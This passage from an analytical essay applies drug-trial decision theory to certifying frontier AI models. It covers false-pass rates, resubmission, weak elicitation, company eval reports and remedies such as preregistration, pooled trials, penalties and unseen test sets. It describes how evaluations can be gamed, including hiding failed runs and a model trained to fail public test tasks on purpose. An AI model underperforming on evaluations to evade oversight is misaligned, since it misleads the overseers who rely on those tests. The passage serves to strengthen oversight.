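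Tetenov (2017) notes in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* that resubmission doesn't make bluffing profitable if the applicant pays the full cost each time. A model with a 1% chance of passing needs 100 tests on average, so if each test costs 1% of what a pass is worth, the applicant spends as much on average as the pass is worth.

Tetenov calculates the highest false-approval rate that would still deter companies from testing drugs they know are ineffective. For an average drug, he divides a trial cost of $119.2 million by a benefit of $802 million and gets 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the limit is about 2.7%. Conventional 5% and 1% tests are therefore strict enough to deter most such trials, but Bates and colleagues worry about proposals to relax them. In the study by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer drugs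 was as high as 27.8%. At that rate, a company with a $50 million trial could expect to profit from submitting a placebo whenever approval was worth more than $180 million. A rule that correctly balances false approvals against false rejections for a fixed set of applicants can be too lenient once it attracts worse ones.

Full deterrence makes most sense if bad proposals are almost unlimited. Tetenov proved in an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), that a regulator who expects some good proposals should set an easier test than the fully deterrent one and accept a few slightly bad products. As the expected share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the best test approaches the fully deterrent one.

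### Where the theory fits AI developers poorly

Trials are a large part of the cost of a new drug, whereas an AI developer has already paid for its model and can automate many of the tests. If testing costs $100,000 and passing is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be below 0.01% to make submitting a dangerous model unprofitable on average. If the danger threshold is a 1% failure rate, this requires 917 trials without a failure, which is affordable. But a harmless model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass only 40% of the time. A certifier could instead charge a $10 million application fee, which would raise the maximum false-pass rate to about 1%.

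Tetenov's draft considers an extreme case of charging applicants a fee. If applicants knew exactly how good their products were, and good products earned more than bad ones, the regulator could set a high enough entry fee and ignore the data. This would work badly for AI, because a dangerous model may be more capable than a harmless one and earn more.

Developers also seldom know whether their model is dangerous. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this problem for drug companies, and Tetenov's draft shows how it can defeat the rule. In one example, a company thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent. Approval would earn the company nothing if the product is harmful and 20 times the cost of the trial if it is excellent. The company therefore expects to profit from the trial, even though the public should expect to lose. Frontier AI companies hope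 for similarly lopsided rewards. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model applicants with uncertain beliefs and look for the threshold that best balances the two errors. This is probably closer to the real problem than deterring deliberate bluffers.

Tetenov assumes that the trial produces credible evidence, and Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant can't secretly affect its outcome. The most serious mismatch with AI certification is that a developer can secretly affect the outcome by eliciting the model's capabilities poorly. In the table above, weak elicitation raised the false-pass rate from 5% to 74%, and no choice of fee would have revealed it.

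The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. It would set the same limit for a model that writes phishing emails and one that helps build a biological weapon if both had the same testing costs and profits. So the certifier also needs to apply the loss ratio and use whichever standard is stricter.

Some omissions make the theory too pessimistic. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, lost reputation and punishment for deliberate bluffing. The few frontier developers must also expect to face the same certifier again, so outright bluffing may well be rare. The formula is still useful for checking whether a proposed test would reward bluffing.

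### What published reports show

Company reports often don't give outsiders enough information to tell whether a model is safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and was close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI still placed it below the danger threshold, without saying what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests on biological and similar weapons for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't compare the scores with human scores.

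Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. If they were roughly comparable, the difference between testers was about ten times the difference between models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

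In what appears to be the Naptime case described earlier, Meta used the low initial score as evidence that a model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack them, which would mean Meta's conclusion was correct even though the test was worthless.

In another example, Anthropic changed its rule for interpreting a test. It said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that a set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It then reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier statement.

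Stein-Perlman admits to choosing the elicitation examples selectively, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples therefore show how large the errors can be, but not how common they are. The review is also from 2025, and companies have since applied stronger safeguards to several models that they could not show to be below a danger threshold.

Kaur's review of nine reports suggests that basic omissions persisted into 2026. All but one of the results lacked an exact count of harmful outcomes or trials, so readers can't calculate an upper bound, and none of the reports described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur offers a reporting template and argues that companies already have most of the information needed to complete it, so filling these gaps should take little work.

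Few companies promise an independent internal check of the work. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve company frameworks a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Developers also interpret their own results, and serious consequences can discourage them from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, such a declaration for one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He writes that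 it felt as if "our risk assessment was subject to distortive pressures".

Karnofsky was arguing for a new policy, and this claim supported that argument. But it is also an unusually frank admission about Karnofsky's own employer, Anthropic, which makes it more credible. Anthropic had applied its stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether they were necessary, at a time when it had the means to do so. That fits the idea that developers find it easier to be cautious when the consequences are minor. OpenAI's response to its Astra model is a counterexample, since the company accepted great cost and delay because it could not rule out danger.

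A developer's incentive to pass its own model matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Staff would have to ignore obvious results to clear a model that is far above a threshold. When a model is close to the threshold, they can question a test, give more weight to a reassuring one or ask for more data, and each choice may be defensible. If failing the model would mean a pause, these choices will tend to favor passing, which raises the false-pass rate for the models that are hardest to judge.

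Anthropic responded in 2026 by dropping the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund think the old rule could have led the company to argue that added risks were small when they weren't, but they worry that the company still largely evaluates its own work. Weaker consequences encourage honest reports but prevent less harm when a model is dangerous. A certifier could instead keep the consequences and set the pass rule before testing, so that staff have less to decide once they know how the result will affect the company.

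### What the remedies would do to the error rates

Advance registration means that the developer records the tests, the number of trials, the grading method and the pass rule before testing. If a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 5% false-pass rate, and reports only the best result, the overall false-pass rate rises to about 23%. Registration prevents this selection and keeps the rate at 5%. A faulty task can make a harmless model fail the registered rule, so the developer should also specify in advance how testers will find and remove faults, whichever way they affect the result.

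Even if developers must register a test in advance, they could try five tests in secret and register the one their model passes. If the model passed by chance, that won't help it in the registered run, but a weak test will be just as easy to pass again. The registration should therefore also cover the elicitation methods and the minimum effort, and the certifier should be able to reject a test that is too easy to pass.

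A certifier can address resubmission by counting all attempts together. Suppose a developer may take up to ten tests of 299 trials each and needs only one with no successes. The certifier could instead combine all 2,990 trials and allow up to 20 successes. A harmless model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would pass about 92% of the time under either rule, so the developer would be equally protected against bad luck. A model exactly at the threshold would pass 40% of the time under the first rule and less than 4% under the second.

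If the developer retrains the model between submissions, the certifier can't combine the results. It can instead divide the permitted error among the submissions, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half as much for each one after that. The total error stays below 5% for any number of submissions. With a threshold of 1%, the first submission would need 368 clean trials, and each later one would need about 69 more than the one before.

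In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue that correcting for multiple tests is appropriate to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses tested. If costs rise in proportion to that number, no correction is needed. AI developers are closer to the first case, since they spend most of their money on building the model. A certifier worried about catastrophe should correct for repeated attempts in either case, because a high fee may discourage developers from submitting a bad model but doesn't make each test more accurate.

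A certifier who can't detect hidden attempts could assume that they happen. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey calculate stricter standards of significance for researchers who keep searching until they find a significant result. Allowing for ten hidden attempts would raise the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528. An honest developer that ran the test only once, on a model with a true rate of 0.1%, would then have a 59% chance of passing instead of 74%, because other developers might hide attempts.

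Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider applicants who choose when to stop testing. They use scores that a bad applicant can't expect to increase, no matter when it stops. One such score is the inverse of the likelihood ratio from the sequential test described earlier, which rises with each failed attempt. This guarantee fails if the developer can abandon a bad run without reporting it and start again.

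Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards in stages. A bad applicant's chance of ever reaching a given score is at most 1 divided by that score. If entry costs $10 million, the certifier could offer a limited release worth $20 million at a score of 4 and a full release worth another $100 million at 20. Each reward is worth at most $5 million on average to a bad applicant, or $10 million in total, so it can't expect to profit from entering. But a model at the threshold could have up to a 25% chance of the limited release, which would be acceptable only if that release could do little harm.

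A developer can't train a model to fail particular test tasks if it hasn't seen them. Suppose a model has learned to fail all 299 tasks in a public test but would succeed at 5% of similar ones. It is certain to pass the public test but would almost never pass one with 299 new tasks. Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain unseen test sets under controlled access. The certifier would have to replace the tasks regularly, because developers learn something from every result. Secret tasks may also contain errors that wrongly make a model fail the test, so the certifier should publish examples and let developers appeal.

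Requiring developers to disclose failed runs lets the certifier make the other corrections. In the earlier example, disclosure would reveal the nine failures behind the pass, turning what looked like strong evidence of safety into strong evidence of danger. However, if every failed run automatically counted against a model, developers might stop doing exploratory tests. They should have to disclose those tests too, but the certifier should judge them by their design instead of simply adding them to the total.

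Penalties for concealment give developers a reason to obey these duties. If hiding results gains a developer $40 million on average and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $400 million to make it unprofitable. The maximum under California's Senate Bill 53 is only $1 million, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The EU's limit of 3% of global turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, which could be enough. The penalty should apply only to hiding results. If it applied to every false pass, developers with honest doubts might not submit useful models.

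Penalties do little to prevent weak elicitation, because it is hard to prove that a team should have tried harder. The certifier can instead measure the testers' detection rate on a positive control and require more clean campaigns if the rate is low, so that a developer would save money by hiring better testers. The developer could still have them work harder on the control than on its own model, so the testers shouldn't know which is which.
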